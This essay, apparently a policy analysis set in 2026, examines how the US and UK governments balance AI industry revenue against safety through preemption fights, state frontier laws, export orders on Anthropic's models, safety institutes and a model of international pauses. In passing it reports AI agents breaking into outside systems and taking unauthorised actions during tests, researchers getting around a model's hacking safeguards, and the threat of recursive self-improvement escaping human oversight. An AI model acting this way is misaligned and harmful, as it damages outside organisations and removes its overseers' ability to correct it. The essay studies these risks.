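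This letter is better evidence of federal priorities than the loss of Biden's reporting duties, because the White House intervened to stop another government from adopting a modest precaution. That precaution would have cost the federal budget nothing and was unlikely to slow any developer. The bill also contained rules to protect children from chatbots, so the White House may have objected to more than the frontier safety provisions.

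### What one national rule would save

The economic case for preemption is that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate uses the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

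Even if the total is right, hardly any of it could come from scrapping frontier safety laws. Those laws bind the few companies that build the largest models, whereas the projected revenue depends on thousands of ordinary businesses adopting AI. Matt Schruers, who leads the association, has given more persuasive examples from other fields. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he describes laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so.

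Preemption can also come with stricter federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the freeze. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors then divided the draft into smaller bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

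The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its risks and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also need a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit. A licensed outside organisation would continuously assess the very largest developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

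The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. This power would be far stronger than any in Biden's order. But it would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on that ground, so officials could not adapt older powers for the purpose.

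Under the bill's standard for acceptable risk, outside assessors would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If those benefits include wealth, a model expected to create enough of it could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. Jones's work on growth and extinction risk shows how much such a judgment depends on the value placed on extra consumption, which the summary does not specify.

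The July version would have barred new state duties on risk reports, audits and incident reporting, and the summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might proceed alone. The revised version is more likely to pass in the new Democratic Congress, but Trump could still veto it.

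### The White House Accord

Trump responded to the incidents of 2026, in which models broke into outside systems, with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

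Companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
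3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord has a sensible structure, similar to the way banks manage risk, but companies face no consequences for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies had to police themselves. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and does not define terms such as "robust internal controls", so each company can choose its own auditor, tests and pass mark.

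In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" put the four layers in place, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise to hold regular meetings. That reading is a little harsh, because the passages of the pact in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include a statement that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

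The accord has no provision on speed, although Amodei had called for a slowdown only two weeks earlier. Gary Marcus, a critic quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that the idea had vanished from the text. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed anyway and called the accord only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

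### Whether voluntary standards are enough

Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that nobody yet knows which tests work best, and that companies can change a bad test within days, while a bad law may last for years. Voluntary agreements also take effect sooner. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law in June 2025, but the law does not take effect until January 2027. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President J.D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Companies may also share more with a government that cooperates with them than with a regulator that could fine them.

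There is some evidence of self-restraint. In the week of the accord, OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. No law required this, and it probably cost the company revenue.

Basu discusses the signing alongside a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee are useful only if executives listen to them, and under the accord outsiders might not find out if executives ignored them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

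Competition makes the problem worse, because a voluntary promise gives a company no assurance that its rivals are being equally careful.

The argument about flexibility also applies to only some laws. Three states have passed laws that let companies choose their tests but require them to publish their methods, follow them and report failures.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger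 of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. The main differences are that companies must register with the state and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

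Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, beginning in 2028. Without an audit, a regulator in California or New York must largely rely on a company's own account of whether it follows its framework.

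The fines are small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The laws are likely to work mainly through publicity, evidence for lawsuits and companies' reluctance to break a written commitment. They also give the accord some force, because California can fine a company that includes the accord's outside audits in its state framework and then skips them.

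Legislators in California and New York weakened their proposals to get these laws enacted. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He also mentioned in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require outside audits or ban dangerous releases.

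A similar ban was removed from the New York bill. The version the legislature passed included that ban and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before the law was final, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text closer to California's.

California had the most to lose from regulating AI because it depended on tax revenue from the AI boom, but it did so anyway. The law it chose mostly requires paperwork from developers, and it had earlier rejected one that might have kept a profitable model off the market. This is some evidence that a government can act against the wishes of much of a vital industry, but poor evidence of how much income it would give up for safety.

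### The same rivalry, different choices

California and the federal government face the same rivalry with China, deal with the same companies and have much the same evidence about the danger. If that rivalry forced governments to deregulate, California would have deregulated too. The rivalry may still matter more to the federal government, because it is responsible for defence. A state can adopt a precaution knowing that the federal government will deal with the consequences if the country falls behind.

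Party explains part of the difference. Democrats governed all three states when they passed their laws, while Republicans held the White House and Congress. But party does not explain why almost every Republican senator voted against the moratorium, or why the Republican who wrote the Utah bill later won a primary easily.

Illinois has less than 4 per cent of the American population but was the first to require audits, although the free-rider argument implies that small jurisdictions will do least. The likely explanation is that Illinois also bears very little of the cost, because the companies it will audit are mostly in California. A national government that counts the companies' losses as its own has less reason to be strict than a state where they have only customers. This explanation fits Illinois and, to a lesser extent, New York, but it makes California's law more surprising.

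In practice, the strictest of the three laws can set the rule for the whole country. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours to satisfy New York also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline, and it would have little reason to audit a safety framework for Illinois alone. So far the frontier laws have created much less of a patchwork than Trump suggested in his December order.

Unlike the federal government, states have no intelligence agencies to tell them what foreign laboratories are doing, and they cannot negotiate a common limit with China. The threat of federal preemption also gives companies a reason to wait before spending much on compliance with state laws. If Congress sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, Illinois's audits would survive alongside federal emergency powers. If it returns to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, federal audits would replace them.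 The worst case for safety is the kind of preemption Trump sought in 2025, which would have removed state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

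## When national security has come before commercial gain

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had rejected compulsory checks on AI models, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Two weeks later the administration persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch. These decisions are strong evidence that governments do not always put economic gain first, because officials restricted products that were ready to sell.

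### The order against Anthropic

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share an underlying system. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

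The government heard about this, and on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export rules also let the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk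 that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement by private letter, with immediate effect.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology or code. Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and get answers, but never receive the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

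The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later found in tests that much weaker models could write the same demonstration code. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the restrictions because these made it harder to repair software.

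On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

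The commercial cost was probably modest. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, but its older models stayed on sale, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A long ban would have cost far more. Rozenshtein thought it could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that risk gave the government a reason to settle quickly.

Britain had no say in any of this. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. According to TNW, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost access to it without warning. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union lost access to Mythos within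 days of negotiating it. Britain got Fable 5 back when every other country did.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and expected to release it in stages, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had raised concerns. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 approved companies got access on 26 June.

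CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying companies alone decide when to release a model and need no permission.

No law required OpenAI to wait, and the company described its delay as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). But it had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure (S&P Global, 2026). A request backed by that threat works much like a licensing system, even though Trump's June order rules licensing out. It is less predictable than licensing,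 though, because companies don't know what standard they have to meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers.

### Security or politics

The order against Anthropic may have been motivated by the government's dispute with the company rather than by national security. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American firm to be given that label, and the two were still in court over it. Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

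The government's decision process was also irregular. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly brought the problem to the administration. Kessler would not confirm this but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from a ban, which makes its warning somewhat more credible.

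Hostility towards Anthropic may explain why it received an order and OpenAI a request, but it cannot explain why the government held back OpenAI at all, since OpenAI's president had paid for campaigns in favour of the light national rules that the White House wanted. Officials also seem to have believed that the hacking abilities were real, since Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign targets. Most likely, a genuine security concern prompted both decisions, and politics made the one against Anthropic harsher.

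Commercial interests recovered quickly in both cases. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. A pause of two or three weeks is a small sacrifice for a government, but it was more than the administration had previously asked of a leading developer.

National security can also work against precautions. On 5 June, a week before the order, the president directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government may use their technology. A company could therefore lose business for refusing to let its models do something dangerous.

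### Chips for China

The United States has accepted a larger and longer commercial loss to keep advanced chips from China, which officials feared would use them for weapons and military intelligence. In August 2022 the Biden administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips in China, and the company warned investors that this put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter. The administration introduced general controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October. It tightened them a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips to stay within the rules.

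Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that the October 2022 export controls got remarkably little media attention. The US government was therefore under little pressure from voters when it imposed a real cost on a major American industry to prevent a harm that might take years to develop. A government that cared only about growth and the next election would have had little reason to do so.

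Trump at first went further. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China under the earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and lobbied to get it back.

In July 2025 the government reversed its decision. Lutnick argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and he linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need from China. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed, in return for 25 per cent. At that rate, every $40 million of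 sales would bring the government $10 million, as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year. Trump promised to protect national security and said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

Lutnick's argument is partly about security. Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia give less business to Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and Beijing was worried enough about dependence to discourage purchases of the H20. But the H20 was no less useful to China's military in July than it had been in April, and the argument for dependence could have been made in April too, so the money and the trade talks better explain the timing of the policy change.

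Enforcement also slackened. By July 2026, the export control bureau had not added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. The gap began around the time of a trade truce with China. Meanwhile, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

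The two policies are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 the administration decided to let China buy chips that can train and run advanced AI. Six months later it cut British hospitals off from a finished model, partly because Chinese intelligence might use it. The chip sales were expected to bring in billions of dollars, much more than the ban on Anthropic's models put at risk.

### What the two institutes do before a release

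Decisions of this kind should depend on knowing what a model can do, so both governments set up institutes to find out. Britain's grew out of a task force and opened in November 2023, the same month the United States announced its own. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

A developer gives the testers early access to a model, sometimes with some safeguards removed. The testers measure dangerous abilities, for instance by asking the model to break into a simulated company network. They then try to get around the safeguards, and tell the developer what they found so that it can make fixes. The developer decides whether the fixes are good enough.

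AISI's work on Mythos shows why governments need such tests. One of its simulated attacks requires 32 steps, from first entry to control of the network. In April 2026, an early version of Mythos became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a later version succeeded in six and was also the first to complete a second simulation. The later version was not a new release, so a single test before launch can go out of date even if the product's name doesn't change.

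The institute also watches for models that act against instructions. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

CAISI has also published useful results. In September 2025 it examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common bypass technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI's work on recent American models has been less visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may pass on findings privately.

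Neither institute can demand a model, insist on more time or delay a launch. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026 but reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision may have been a one-off, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. But if American companies come to see early access as a favour for their own government, Britain will lose it however good its testers are.

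### CAISI on the sidelines

CAISI could in principle have supplied the evidence for the decisions of June 2026, but the administration spent the spring weakening it. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took the job, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer, which lists these events, calls CAISI's part in the Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions peripheral.

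Kessler gave Congress a different impression. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he pointed to CAISI and said the government makes independent assessments. CAISI seems to have tested the models days before the order, and its new director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what they could do. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. If so, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that led to the ban.

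The weakening of CAISI is poor evidence that the administration put growth first, because CAISI is a small office with about $15 million this year, including a loan, and its testing hardly slows the industry. Sincere doubt about the risk doesn't explain the weakening well either, since a government in doubt would want more evidence. Political distrust of the people who produced the evidence is a simpler explanation. As a result, officials took drastic action against one model on thin evidence, and they could as easily overlook a more dangerous one.

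A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the centre harder to dismantle by writing its role into law, and would raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would not require any company or official to act on the centre's findings.

### From safety to security in London

In February 2025, UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement said that a revitalised institute would increase public confidence in AI and so encourage its use, which would bring growth and "put more money in people's pockets". It also publicised a partnership with Anthropic to find economic opportunities. All the specific dangers it named came from people misusing AI, such as terrorists, hackers, fraudsters and child abusers. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

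Ten days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, described a wider remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the government also had to consider risks from "the models themselves". He told Parliament the same in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). The letter is a better guide to the institute's purpose than the announcement, which promoted a growth policy, because MPs could later hold Kyle to what he had written to them.

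The institute's later work supports the letter. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which began with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute therefore kept working on loss of control after the name change, though many had feared it would cut back, and its publications and funding suggest that this work grew. Publications do not show how staff divided their time, however, and some people may have moved to the crime team from other subjects.

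### AISI's letter and the attack on the benefits system

The clearest sign that loss of control stayed on the agenda was a warning from the AI Security Institute's directors in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement might soon make AI improve faster than people can oversee it.

They based the warning on the institute's research and on figures from the companies. Anthropic said its Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. For each day an OpenAI researcher worked, the agents they directed did nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), about 30,000 agents work at the same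 time on Anthropic's internal platform. People cannot check that much work, so companies must use other AI systems to check it. Any mistakes those systems miss may affect the next generation of models.

The directors thought several things might slow progress, including a shortage of computing power and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Many of the figures are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely without people. Still, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

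Burnham presented the letter to senior MPs on 30 November, three days after a more immediate problem became public at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions. The department had lost some online services and then confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. The government had not named the attackers or their tools, benefit payments continued, and no evidence had yet emerged that the attackers had taken customers' data.

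The attack was part of a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks. Organisations reported more of them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre said that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no new abilities.

Burnham's emphasis had changed a good deal since July. Head Topics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, a summary of a critical Daily Mail article, says he admitted he had needed persuading to include an AI minister in the Cabinet. By the end of November he was describing a "dangerous tipping point" and planning to chair a Cabinet committee on AI himself. He also told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since he took office. A prime minister who had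 been sincerely unsure of the danger would probably change in this way as evidence arrived.

However, the government responded differently to the two dangers. After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of the department and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament when the attack happened. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher penalties for those that don't. For AI that escapes human control, the government proposed an international agreement to be negotiated in 2027, and AISI planned to draft voluntary standards for developers.

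### Which dangers make governments act

These cases suggest that governments act most firmly when harm is close, visible and caused by an enemy, but the record only partly fits that pattern.

| Case | How close the harm was | Who would cause it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports, 2022 | Years away | China's military | Binding controls |
| Chip exports, 2025 | Years away | China's military | Looser controls and a share of the revenue |
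| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Close | Hackers and foreign intelligence | Binding order, lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Close | Hackers and foreign governments | Request, with a 13-day delay |
| AI agents breaking into outside systems, 2026 | Already happening | The AI systems themselves | Voluntary accord in Washington, money for AISI in London |
| Benefits system, November 2026 | Already happening | Unidentified attackers | Reviews, with a cyber law on the way |
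| AI outpacing human control, November 2026 | Uncertain, perhaps from 2027 | The AI systems themselves | Planned voluntary standards and diplomacy |

The US government seems to respond more strongly to a danger that comes from an enemy than to one that is immediate. In 2022 it imposed binding chip controls to address a slow danger from China, but when American AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, Trump settled for a voluntary pledge. Even with China as the enemy, the chip controls did not stay in place once sales could benefit Nvidia, the trade talks and the Treasury.

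Part of the difference may come from the law. Congress wrote export powers with foreign enemies in mind, so a commerce secretary can use them by sending a single letter. No similar power covers a model that escapes its makers' control, and a president would probably have to ask Congress for one. The law explains less in Trump's case, because he cancelled the reporting duties that Biden had based on an older defence law. It explains even less in Britain, where the government has a large majority and could have introduced its promised bill.

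AISI can show a minister a model breaking into a simulated network, but nobody can demonstrate an irreversible loss of control before it happens. A government that required equally strong evidence of every danger would therefore act on hacking first, even if it cared just as much about long-term dangers.

The type of action is as important as its timing. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) observes that officials are asking who may use a model rather than whether it should exist. Restricting users is a sensible defence against hackers and spies, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, which would arise inside a laboratory, where companies increasingly use their strongest models for months before releasing them. Anthropic could have complied fully with the June order by keeping Fable 5 for its own American researchers,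 while continuing to automate the development of the model's successor.

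## International agreements and the cost of slowing down alone

Limiting development inside laboratories would reduce the danger from recursive self-improvement more directly than limiting who may use a finished model. But it faces the objection Trump made to a slowdown in September 2026, that China would carry on. The strength of this objection depends on how long a leading country can stop before a rival overtakes it, and on whether the two could rely on each other to stop together.

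### How long a leader can stop alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign competitor to Li Gan's model of racing companies. A leading country develops AI, and a follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up what the leader has already discovered. Gan calls the second process diffusion and assumes that it closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. With a gap of G, the follower moves at speed a + δG.

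If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. With a constant research speed, the number of months it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap on the day the leader stops. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, and δ must be about 13 per cent a month. The follower then closes 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

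In the full model, where growing computing power and better AI also speed up research, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7 per cent.

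All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first finishes developing its AI, perhaps because it uses that AI to defend against the other's. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the probability is 99 per cent in a race, 94 per cent after the leader's pause and 79 per cent after the two-year joint pause.

Slowing down permanently is harder for a leader than stopping for a while. Under the common rule from Gan's earlier paper, the leader's laboratories put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, they must use at least 0.85 per cent, and the global risk is then 72 per cent, most of it from the follower. A cap on monthly risk is even worse, raising the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. It slows the leader late, when AI models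 are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up at a high level of capability. In this model, a badly designed domestic rule could therefore make the world less safe.

The real American lead over China is probably close to the one in the simplified example. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts it at around seven months. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV. Even if every American laboratory had stopped for those six weeks, the follower in the example would have closed only about a fifth of the gap. The objection about China is much stronger against a pause of a year or more.

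Governments can also make a lead last longer. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, for example through better laboratory security, gives the leader another 2.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, adds 1.5 months. The chip sales that Trump allowed in 2025 shorten the lead.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

For a longer pause, each government has to believe that the other is not secretly carrying on. Gan gives each country these values for the possible outcomes:

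| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret while its rival waits | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. They therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer 2.5.

Now suppose inspectors uncover secret work at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which it can still respond effectively. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

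e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least 0.383, or a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time. The shorter the time to respond, the more intensive the monitoring has to be.

In the example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives 6.9 months. If a country has less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

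The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to respond if a follower starts cheating, even if everyone has complied until then. Computing power keeps doubling every six months because the pause limits research on stronger models, not the supply of chips. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same models it had when the pause began, but far more computing power to improve them.

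| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries can gain from the agreement until month 18.9. After that they would rather race than pay for enough inspection, although the visible gap between them has not changed.

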